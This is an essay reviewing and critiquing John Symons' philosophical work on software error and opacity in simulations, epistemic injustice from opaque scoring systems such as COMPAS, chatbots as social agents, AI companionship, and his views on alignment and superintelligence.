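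One remedy is to divide a program into modules and test each separately. Symons and Alvarado reply that interactions between modules create new paths that no test of a single module covers. They cite weather and climate modelling, where seven decades of work have brought an improvement of only about a day per decade. That figure comes from weather forecasting, and means that every ten years forecasters can predict the weather about a day further ahead with the same accuracy. This seems to count against their argument, because forecasters made these gains with enormous programs that nobody can test completely, partly by comparing forecasts with the weather that followed.

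Symons and Alvarado's main example is Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008 to detect flu outbreaks from people's searches. It missed the 2009 H1N1 pandemic and later overestimated flu in 100 out of 108 weeks. Researchers have blamed outbreaks outside the usual season, differences in age and region, the neglect of standard statistical methods, and Google's changes to its search engine, which altered what people searched for. Symons and Alvarado mainly stress that the cause remained unclear, and they argue that untestable program paths and legacy code make such failures hard to diagnose.

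That is plausible, but none of the proposed explanations is a coding error. A bug-free program would have failed in the same way if it relied on search terms that stopped tracking the disease. Researchers discovered the failure by comparing the estimates with reports from clinics. The case is good evidence that an opaque system can be hard to repair, but weaker evidence that path complexity caused the failure.

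### Trust by default or trust by evidence

Even if nobody can check a simulation completely, scientists might have a right to rely on it by default. Philosophers call this kind of right an epistemic entitlement, which allows people to hold some beliefs without having evidence for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* lists testimony as a possible source. Someone who asks a stranger the way to the station can normally believe the answer without checking the stranger's track record. Some philosophers extend the idea to computers. A shop clerk relies on the till to add up prices without knowing how it works, and a scientist may rely on a simulation in a similar way.

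In *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation*, Symons and Alvarado (2019) argue that the norms of scientific investigation differ from those of everyday life, and that trust in simulations should rest on empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theory. In their view, a simulation without this support may be a source of insight, but it should not guide decisions where a mistake could be harmful or expensive.

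The till example supports Symons and Alvarado's case better than it first appears to. The clerk needs no evidence that the till is reliable because other people have it. The manufacturer tested the machine, and the shop's accounts would soon show if it added wrongly. A new simulation of something nobody has observed has no such record. But no climate scientist can personally check every component colleagues have written, so Symons and Alvarado's requirement is more reasonable for a research community than for each of its members.

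Defenders of computational reliabilism, a middle position, hold that a user can gain knowledge from an opaque simulation if the process that produced the result is reliable, which past successes and tests of the program can help to show. *Grounds for trust* (2019) develops the view and counts Symons and Horner among those who want to admit opacity without giving up knowledge. In practice, the view may differ little from Symons and Alvarado's, since both require evidence of reliability. *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt* blames modellers who have failed to adopt sound software engineering. If that is right, modellers could remove much of the difficulty long before they reached the limits of testing.

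### The covid-19 simulator

In March 2020, forecasts from an epidemic simulator built at Imperial College London influenced the British government's decision to impose a COVID-19 lockdown. Symons and Horner used the simulator as a case study in their 2020 paper *Software Engineering Standards for Epidemiological Modeling*. They argue that modellers should build and evaluate epidemic simulations under safety-critical standards, like those for software that controls cars and aircraft.

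The proposal follows from the 2014 paper's point that the amount of testing a program needs depends on what happens if it fails. A mistake in a throwaway script that adds whole numbers hardly matters. An untested path in a pacemaker's software could disturb a patient's heartbeat, so designers normally keep that software very simple. An epidemic simulator is far more complicated, yet an error in it could affect millions of people.

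Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, reran the Imperial code in 2020 and reproduced the main results of the March report. This showed that the published numbers came from the program, but it couldn't show that the program was correct, because a faulty program can give the same wrong answer twice. Under safety-critical standards, engineers must do more, such as write down requirements and create tests that trace back to them.

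The difficulty is that governments had to decide within weeks, and without the simulator they would have relied on simpler models or guesswork. It seems more practical to require high standards between epidemics, when modellers have years to prepare. Even then, following engineering standards would not show how infectious a new virus is or how people will behave in a lockdown, nor would it guarantee correct code. In their verification paper, Symons and Horner discuss Toyota cars that accelerated unintentionally and whose software nobody can fully verify. They argue that engineers and company leaders shouldn't be the only ones to decide how much risk is acceptable in return for better cars.

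### Software error and AI in science

In *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents*, Symons and Horner (2017) argue that the limits on testing software would remain even if machines did the science. They imagine a "post-human" inquirer limited only by mathematics, the speed of light and the finite lifetime of the universe. If each test took about three billionths of a second, the time light takes to travel a metre, this inquirer would still need about 10,000 lifetimes of the universe to test every path in a 1,000-line program. For a million-line program, the number of paths has about 30,000 digits.

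Symons and Horner argue against a view they trace to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, that inquiry would answer any clear question if people carried it far enough. Finite inquirers need tools that follow rules to get beyond their natural abilities, and software is the main example. Symons and Horner argue that the more inquirers rely on such tools, the less control they have over error. In a footnote they add that this doesn't make software-based science less reliable than other science, and nobody has the statistics to compare the two.

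The argument works against an inquirer who must know about every possible error, but has less force against one who only needs to check a particular result. The philosopher Eamon Duede argued in 2023 that the opacity of neural networks need not matter in scientific discovery, because scientists can treat a network's output as a lead and justify it by other means. Mathematicians working with DeepMind had done this in 2021, when a network helped them notice a connection between different properties of knots and they then proved a theorem about it. Symons and Alvarado's position is compatible with this, since they accept ungrounded simulations as sources of insight.

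Some computer-generated proofs are too long for anyone to read, so another program has to check them. Something must then check that program, and so on. Symons and Horner describe this regress for tools that check software. The only way they see to end it is with a checker small enough to test completely. They doubt that anyone will find one, because the programs they consider need about 10⁴⁵ paths just to read the code.

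Proof assistants, programs for writing and checking formal proofs, come close to that escape. In many of them, a small core called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from a short list of logical rules. The system that found the proof can be large and opaque, because a correct kernel rejects any invalid step. Some kernels have only a few hundred lines of code. Even these may have too many paths to test one by one, but experts can read and reason about the whole kernel, and other people can write independent programs to check the same proof. Duede and Kevin Davey argued in 2024 that people can gain mathematical knowledge from an opaque AI system in this way, even when the proof is too long for a human to survey.

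In practice, the argument therefore does not apply to machine-checked proofs. The hardware, or every checker at once, could still be faulty, but errors are more likely in handwritten proofs. Someone must still check that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. Most of science has no equivalent of the kernel. If an AI system predicts the shape of a protein, there is no proof to check, so biologists need either an experiment or a good record of earlier predictions for similar proteins.

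## AI, epistemic injustice and social relations

Unlike a biologist who can test a program's output with an experiment, people whose parole or promotion depends on such output usually can't check it and may not be able to persuade anyone else to. In *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies*, Symons and Alvarado (2022) argue that this can wrong them as knowers, in addition to any other harm it does them. By data science technologies they mean machine learning, statistical modelling, AI and similar techniques.

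### Fricker's two injustices

The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "epistemic injustice" in 2007 for wrongs that people suffer in their capacity as knowers. She described two forms:

- In testimonial injustice, a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice, as when police officers disbelieve a man because he is black.
- In hermeneutical injustice, people can't make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because their society has no concept for it. It has none because people like them have had little say in forming its concepts.

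Fricker's example of hermeneutical injustice is Carmita Wood, whom a man at work subjected to unwanted advances before the term "sexual harassment" existed. Symons and Alvarado apply Fricker's ideas to technology through four claims:

1. Data science technologies can lower people's standing as knowers or their credibility as witnesses.
2. This harm is distinct from others, such as losing money or liberty, even though they often occur together.
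3. It matters morally even if no other harm follows.
4. Only some of it is unjust. It is unjust when people wrongly lose standing because of their marginal or subordinate position.

The paper illustrates the second and third claims with the sitcom *Everybody Hates Chris*. Chris is a black teenager at a mostly white school, and his teacher gives him extra help because she assumes he is less able. She even applies for a scholarship for him that is meant for children of single parents who rent their homes. When he tells her that he lives with both parents and they own their house, she replies, "Sure you do." She wrongs him even though she gives him more help than his classmates. The example is convincing, but it doesn't involve a computer, so the first claim needs other evidence.

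### Glenn Rodríguez and the secret score

Symons and Alvarado's main evidence is the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, which they take largely from the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler. Rodríguez had been a model of rehabilitation, but the parole board denied him parole, citing his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely someone is to commit another crime. COMPAS relies partly on a survey, and an evaluator fills in some of the answers. The company that makes COMPAS treats the weight of each answer as a trade secret.

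Rodríguez compared his score and answers with those of other prisoners and worked out that one question had probably counted heavily against him. His supervisor agreed and wrote to ask for a new assessment, but nothing changed. Without the weights, nobody outside the company could confirm that Rodríguez was right. Wexler explains that a defendant who wants privileged evidence often has to convince a judge that it could be necessary to his case, which is hard to do before he has seen it.

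Symons and Alvarado call this a hermeneutical injustice, because at first Rodríguez couldn't understand what had happened to him or that he had no way to challenge it. They add that the supervisor lost standing as a witness, since officials trusted the score over someone who dealt with the prisoner directly. But they think only Rodríguez suffered an injustice. The supervisor, the lawyer and the board members couldn't see how COMPAS worked either, but they had chosen to take part and their own freedom didn't depend on the score.

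It seems clear that the system treated Rodríguez badly, but less clear that he suffered hermeneutical injustice. Wood lacked a concept, whereas Rodríguez knew what a mistake was, found what looked like one and explained it well enough to convince his supervisor. He lacked information that a company was keeping from him. Publishing the weights would have solved much of his problem, but no document could have given Wood the concept she needed.

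Symons and Alvarado also write that no amount of education seems able to overcome this kind of opacity. That may be true of some large neural networks, but the obstacle they describe in Rodríguez's case was mainly secrecy. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a simple formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. A court could give every prisoner a one-page copy of such a formula.

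The argument over race and COMPAS is better evidence that ordinary people struggle to recognise these harms. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as likely reoffenders almost twice as often as white ones. Critics replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for black and white defendants. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova then proved that an imperfect score generally can't meet both standards of fairness if the two groups reoffend at different rates. Symons and Alvarado therefore go too far when they say that the journalists' method turned out to be faulty. The dispute is largely about which standard to use, and few prisoners could follow it without a statistician's help.

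### Injustice without a prejudiced hearer

The workplace example is imaginary, although companies such as Academic Analytics sell universities data on how their staff compare with those elsewhere. An art historian has an offer from another university. The dean's software predicts that her leaving would not affect her university's reputation, so the dean makes no counter-offer. Her department head objects that she would be a serious loss. In art history, exhibition catalogues and edited volumes can matter a great deal and citation counts matter little, but the software may apply the standards of the sciences. The head can't check whether it does, because its method is secret.

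Symons and Alvarado consider this a mild testimonial injustice against the head of department. They compare the software to an outside consultant who knows nothing about art history and arrives with a checklist and a calculator. A dean who trusted the consultant more than the head would obviously be making a mistake, and the head could at least dispute the checklist.

But the dean in this story has no prejudice against art historians or heads of department, and Fricker does not count innocent mistakes as testimonial injustice. Symons and Alvarado point out that she doesn't require malice, but a hearer can be prejudiced without being malicious. They attribute the head's loss of credibility to subordinate rank instead of prejudice. If the dean would also trust the software over a fellow dean, though, the head's rank explains why the head can't overrule the decision, but not why the dean disbelieves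 the head.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson suggested a way around this in 2012, when she extended Fricker's idea from individuals to institutions. If a university's rules always favour the software over the testimony of departments that it measures badly, art historians will keep losing credibility they deserve, even if no dean thinks less of them. Testimonial injustice can therefore probably occur without a prejudiced hearer, but showing this requires a pattern of cases, and the example of the dean is a single imagined case.

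Symons and Alvarado accept that if the software judged better, the head should defer to it and would suffer no epistemic harm. An accurate score that anyone could understand would therefore remove most of their complaint, though perhaps not all of it, because a score can be accurate on average and wrong about a particular person. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that correctly predicts that a man will go to the cinema every week. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Officials who won't listen to a prisoner because the score is usually right may miss a fact that makes it wrong in his case.

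Finally, the authors claim that these injustices are specific to the technology, meaning that it is both necessary and sufficient for them. Their own examples count against this. The consultant could do the same wrong with a calculator, and the authors accept that opaque software for sorting handwritten addresses is harmless. A safer claim is that opaque software makes such wrongs easier to commit and harder to discover.

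### Later accounts

Milano and Prunkl, in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, agree that opacity is important but focus on isolation. Websites show each person different posts, prices and advertisements, so users can't easily compare their experiences. They call this epistemic fragmentation. A woman who sees only advertisements for low-paid jobs may know what discrimination is, but she can't tell that it is happening to her unless she finds out what men see.

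Isolation also mattered in Wood's case. She came to understand her experience after she talked to Lin Farley, who had been discussing unwanted advances with students in a seminar at Cornell. By contrast, researchers, not patients, discovered that an American health-care algorithm gave black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients. The algorithm used past spending on care as a measure of need, and black patients had used less care.

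This revision fits Rodríguez's case better than the original account. He had the right concepts but not the evidence to apply them, and he made progress because he could compare answers with other men in the same prison. People who apply for loans through an app rarely meet, so they have less chance to do this.

Miragoli (2024), in *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice*, traces the problem to machine learning's tendency to favour whatever is common in its data. In Miragoli's example, a girl named Irina searches online to understand her feelings for other girls and finds mostly heterosexual perspectives and sexualised material. The search hinders her as an inquirer, which Miragoli calls zetetic injustice. Miragoli overstates how closely such systems follow the majority, since current language models can answer many questions about rare subjects. But if the argument is even partly right, transparency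 is not enough, because a company could publish everything about its search engine and still serve Irina badly.

### Chatbots as social agents

Unlike COMPAS, which produces a score for people to act on, a chatbot converses with people, who may treat it as an assistant, a friend or a lover. In *Social Agency for Artifacts*, Symons and Abumusab (2024) ask whether this makes the chatbot an agent.

Many philosophers set a threshold for agency. On the standard view since the 1950s, agents must have intentions, and Kenneth Himma adds that they must be conscious. A chatbot that has neither is simply not an agent. Engineers tend to define agency much more broadly, and one AI textbook counts worms, thermostats, companies and countries as agents. Symons and Abumusab think that both approaches hide important differences, and that it is better to ask what kind of agency something has and how much.

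A self-driving car may have a high degree of agency on a quiet motorway and less in a crowded city centre. It can also be good at one kind of action and poor at another. When an ambulance has to get through a narrow street in Lisbon, pedestrians may expect cars to drive partly onto the pavement, which might alarm pedestrians in San Francisco. A car that steers well but doesn't understand such customs has a lot of spatial agency but very little social agency. The authors argue that investigators need these distinctions to divide responsibility for a crash between driver and developer.

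Symons and Abumusab take their minimum standard for agency from Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, who set three conditions in 2009. An agent must be distinct from its surroundings, be a source of activity, and regulate what it does according to norms. A gliding bird that adjusts its course is a source of activity in this sense, but a cloud is not. Symons and Abumusab argue that a chatbot meets all three conditions within a conversation, because it is a separate party to the exchange, shapes its replies, and follows rules, such as the 23 that DeepMind gave its chatbot Sparrow. This makes the chatbot a minimal social agent, but not a moral agent that people could properly praise or blame, and it doesn't give the chatbot a human's place in a social hierarchy.

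The condition about norms is the most problematic. Barandiaran and colleagues also require that an agent's activity help keep the agent going, as when a bacterium swims towards food. The bacterium's norms come from its own needs, whereas DeepMind gave Sparrow its norms. If rules from outside are enough, a thermostat follows a norm too. Symons and Abumusab could reply that a thermostat has far less agency than a chatbot, but they don't provide a scale for measuring agency. They also appeal to common sense to show that people really converse with chatbots, although they warn elsewhere that it is a poor guide to what chatbots are.

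Studying separately whether a chatbot can adapt to a user, reconsider its goals or reflect on its reasons may be more useful than labelling it, and researchers can do so without deciding whether it is "really" an agent. The paper's examples of social harm don't depend on that decision either. By May 2023 about 1,000 people were paying a dollar a minute to talk to CarynAI, a "virtual girlfriend" that imitated a Snapchat influencer. Even if every customer consents and nobody's data leaks, widespread use could change what people expect of a partner. Similarly, it may suit each employee to send an AI system to a meeting, but if everyone does so, the employees no longer meet.

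### Companions and obligations

In *Close Personal Relationships with People and Artifacts*, Symons and Sanwoolu (2025) deny that an AI companion can be a friend, even if it behaves exactly like a person. They ask what would be missing from an imagined future in which AI companions have ended loneliness, public health has improved and people prefer the companions to each other.

Their answer is obligations to particular people, which philosophers call agent-relative. If your daughter forgets her lunch, you may take it to her without dividing it among the children at her school who have none. Such obligations are part of the relationship itself, because being a parent involves favouring your own child, even if an impartial observer might say that every hungry child has an equal claim. Companionship and good health are different, because people could in principle get them in other ways, even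 from a pill.

Symons and Sanwoolu exclude AI partly because human attention is scarce. In the film *Her*, a lonely writer, Theodore, falls in love with an AI system, Samantha, and then learns that she is talking to thousands of other people. A person who spends time with Theodore has less time for others, whereas Samantha gives up nothing by talking to him. Engineers could build in scarcity by limiting a companion's relationships, energy or lifespan, but they argue that this wouldn't be enough, because a companion must also be able to judge what it owes to whom.

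They test this with Parentbot, an imaginary AI parent to very many children. Each copy favours its own child, but the children sometimes compete for the same thing. If Parentbot arranges fair outcomes for all of them, it stops favouring each one and spoils the contests they wanted to enter. But human parents face a similar conflict when two siblings want the same prize, and this doesn't disqualify them as parents. Separate copies could also act for separate children, as lawyers do for opposing clients.

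The paper's more technical argument is that machine learning can't weigh different kinds of value. Training adjusts a model to improve a single number, such as its total prediction error, so every consideration must be put on one scale. People can choose without a common scale. For example, someone who has promised to feed a friend's cat twice a day might decide that, just this once, seeing a favourite comedian matters more than one of the feedings.

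This confuses how engineers train a system with how the trained system decides. Engineers use the training score to adjust the model, but the model needn't use it when somebody later asks about the cat. Natural selection also worked on roughly one measure, the number of surviving descendants, and it produced people who care about promises, cats and comedy. Current models may weigh values badly, but showing that would require testing their judgments, because the mathematics of training doesn't settle it.

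A simpler argument would combine the two papers. If chatbots are social agents but not moral agents, they can't owe anyone loyalty, and nobody can blame them for being disloyal. Since friendship consists partly of such obligations, a chatbot can't be a friend. This argument depends on the premise that chatbots aren't moral agents, which neither paper tries to prove. It is compatible with Symons and Sanwoolu's view that isolated people who have no better option will probably be better off with an AI companion, though they also think that those who believe they have a close relationship with one are mistaken.

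### Medicine, policy and long-term risk

Symons has also helped to study what professionals think of AI. *Perceptions and attitudes toward artificial intelligence among frontline physicians and physicians' assistants* (Dean, Seecheran et al., 2024) reports a survey of clinicians registered with the Kansas State Board of Healing Arts, conducted in February and March 2023. Participants rated their views on five-point scales, and the researchers wanted to know whether familiarity with AI affected the ratings. A survey taken at one time can't establish that, because clinicians who already liked AI may have chosen to read more about it. The answers also date from a few months after ChatGPT's release, so they are a poor guide to what clinicians think in late 2026.

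In public, Symons mostly discusses AI as a social and political matter. He hosts a podcast on such questions, described in the University of Kansas Institute for Information Sciences' *Center for Cyber-Social Dynamics Podcast Explores the Effects Emerging Technologies Have* (2024). In April 2025 he was a guest on Caveat, a podcast about privacy, surveillance and cybersecurity policy, in an episode recorded at a conference that the FBI and the university held in Lawrence. According to CyberWire's *Caveat Live* (2025), he discussed the philosophical issues in AI and how they should affect policy decisions.

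Symons discusses catastrophic risk and AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend or in line with human values, in an essay for the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* on Matthew Liao's 2020 collection *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Neither topic appears in any title on his own list of publications.

In *Review Essay*, Symons (2025) writes that alignment is a widely assumed goal but poorly understood. He considers Peter Railton's proposal that AI should learn morality as children do, by watching how others act and respond. Symons objects that someone must first choose what the AI watches, and asks whether it should learn about sex from Pornhub or about race from 4chan. Data about people's preferences can't settle that choice, because it doesn't show which preferences are good. He concludes that AI needs teachers who can criticise the norms of their own community. His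 objection to copying behaviour is fair, but it leaves open who should choose the teachers when communities disagree.

Symons thinks that some of the collection's essays rely on "unrealistically optimistic predictions" about how soon superintelligence will arrive. He gives no forecast of his own, and AI has advanced considerably since he wrote this. He compares the idea of superintelligence to the state of nature, the imagined life without government that early modern philosophers used to think about politics. He argues that questions about how to share great wealth or govern rapid change are worth asking whether or not superintelligence ever comes. His main complaint is that the book's section on near-term problems has no essays on privacy, bias, opacity or trust. He calls it prudent to think about existential risks from new technologies, but says that AI ethics must also deal with the social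 harms that data-driven systems have already caused.
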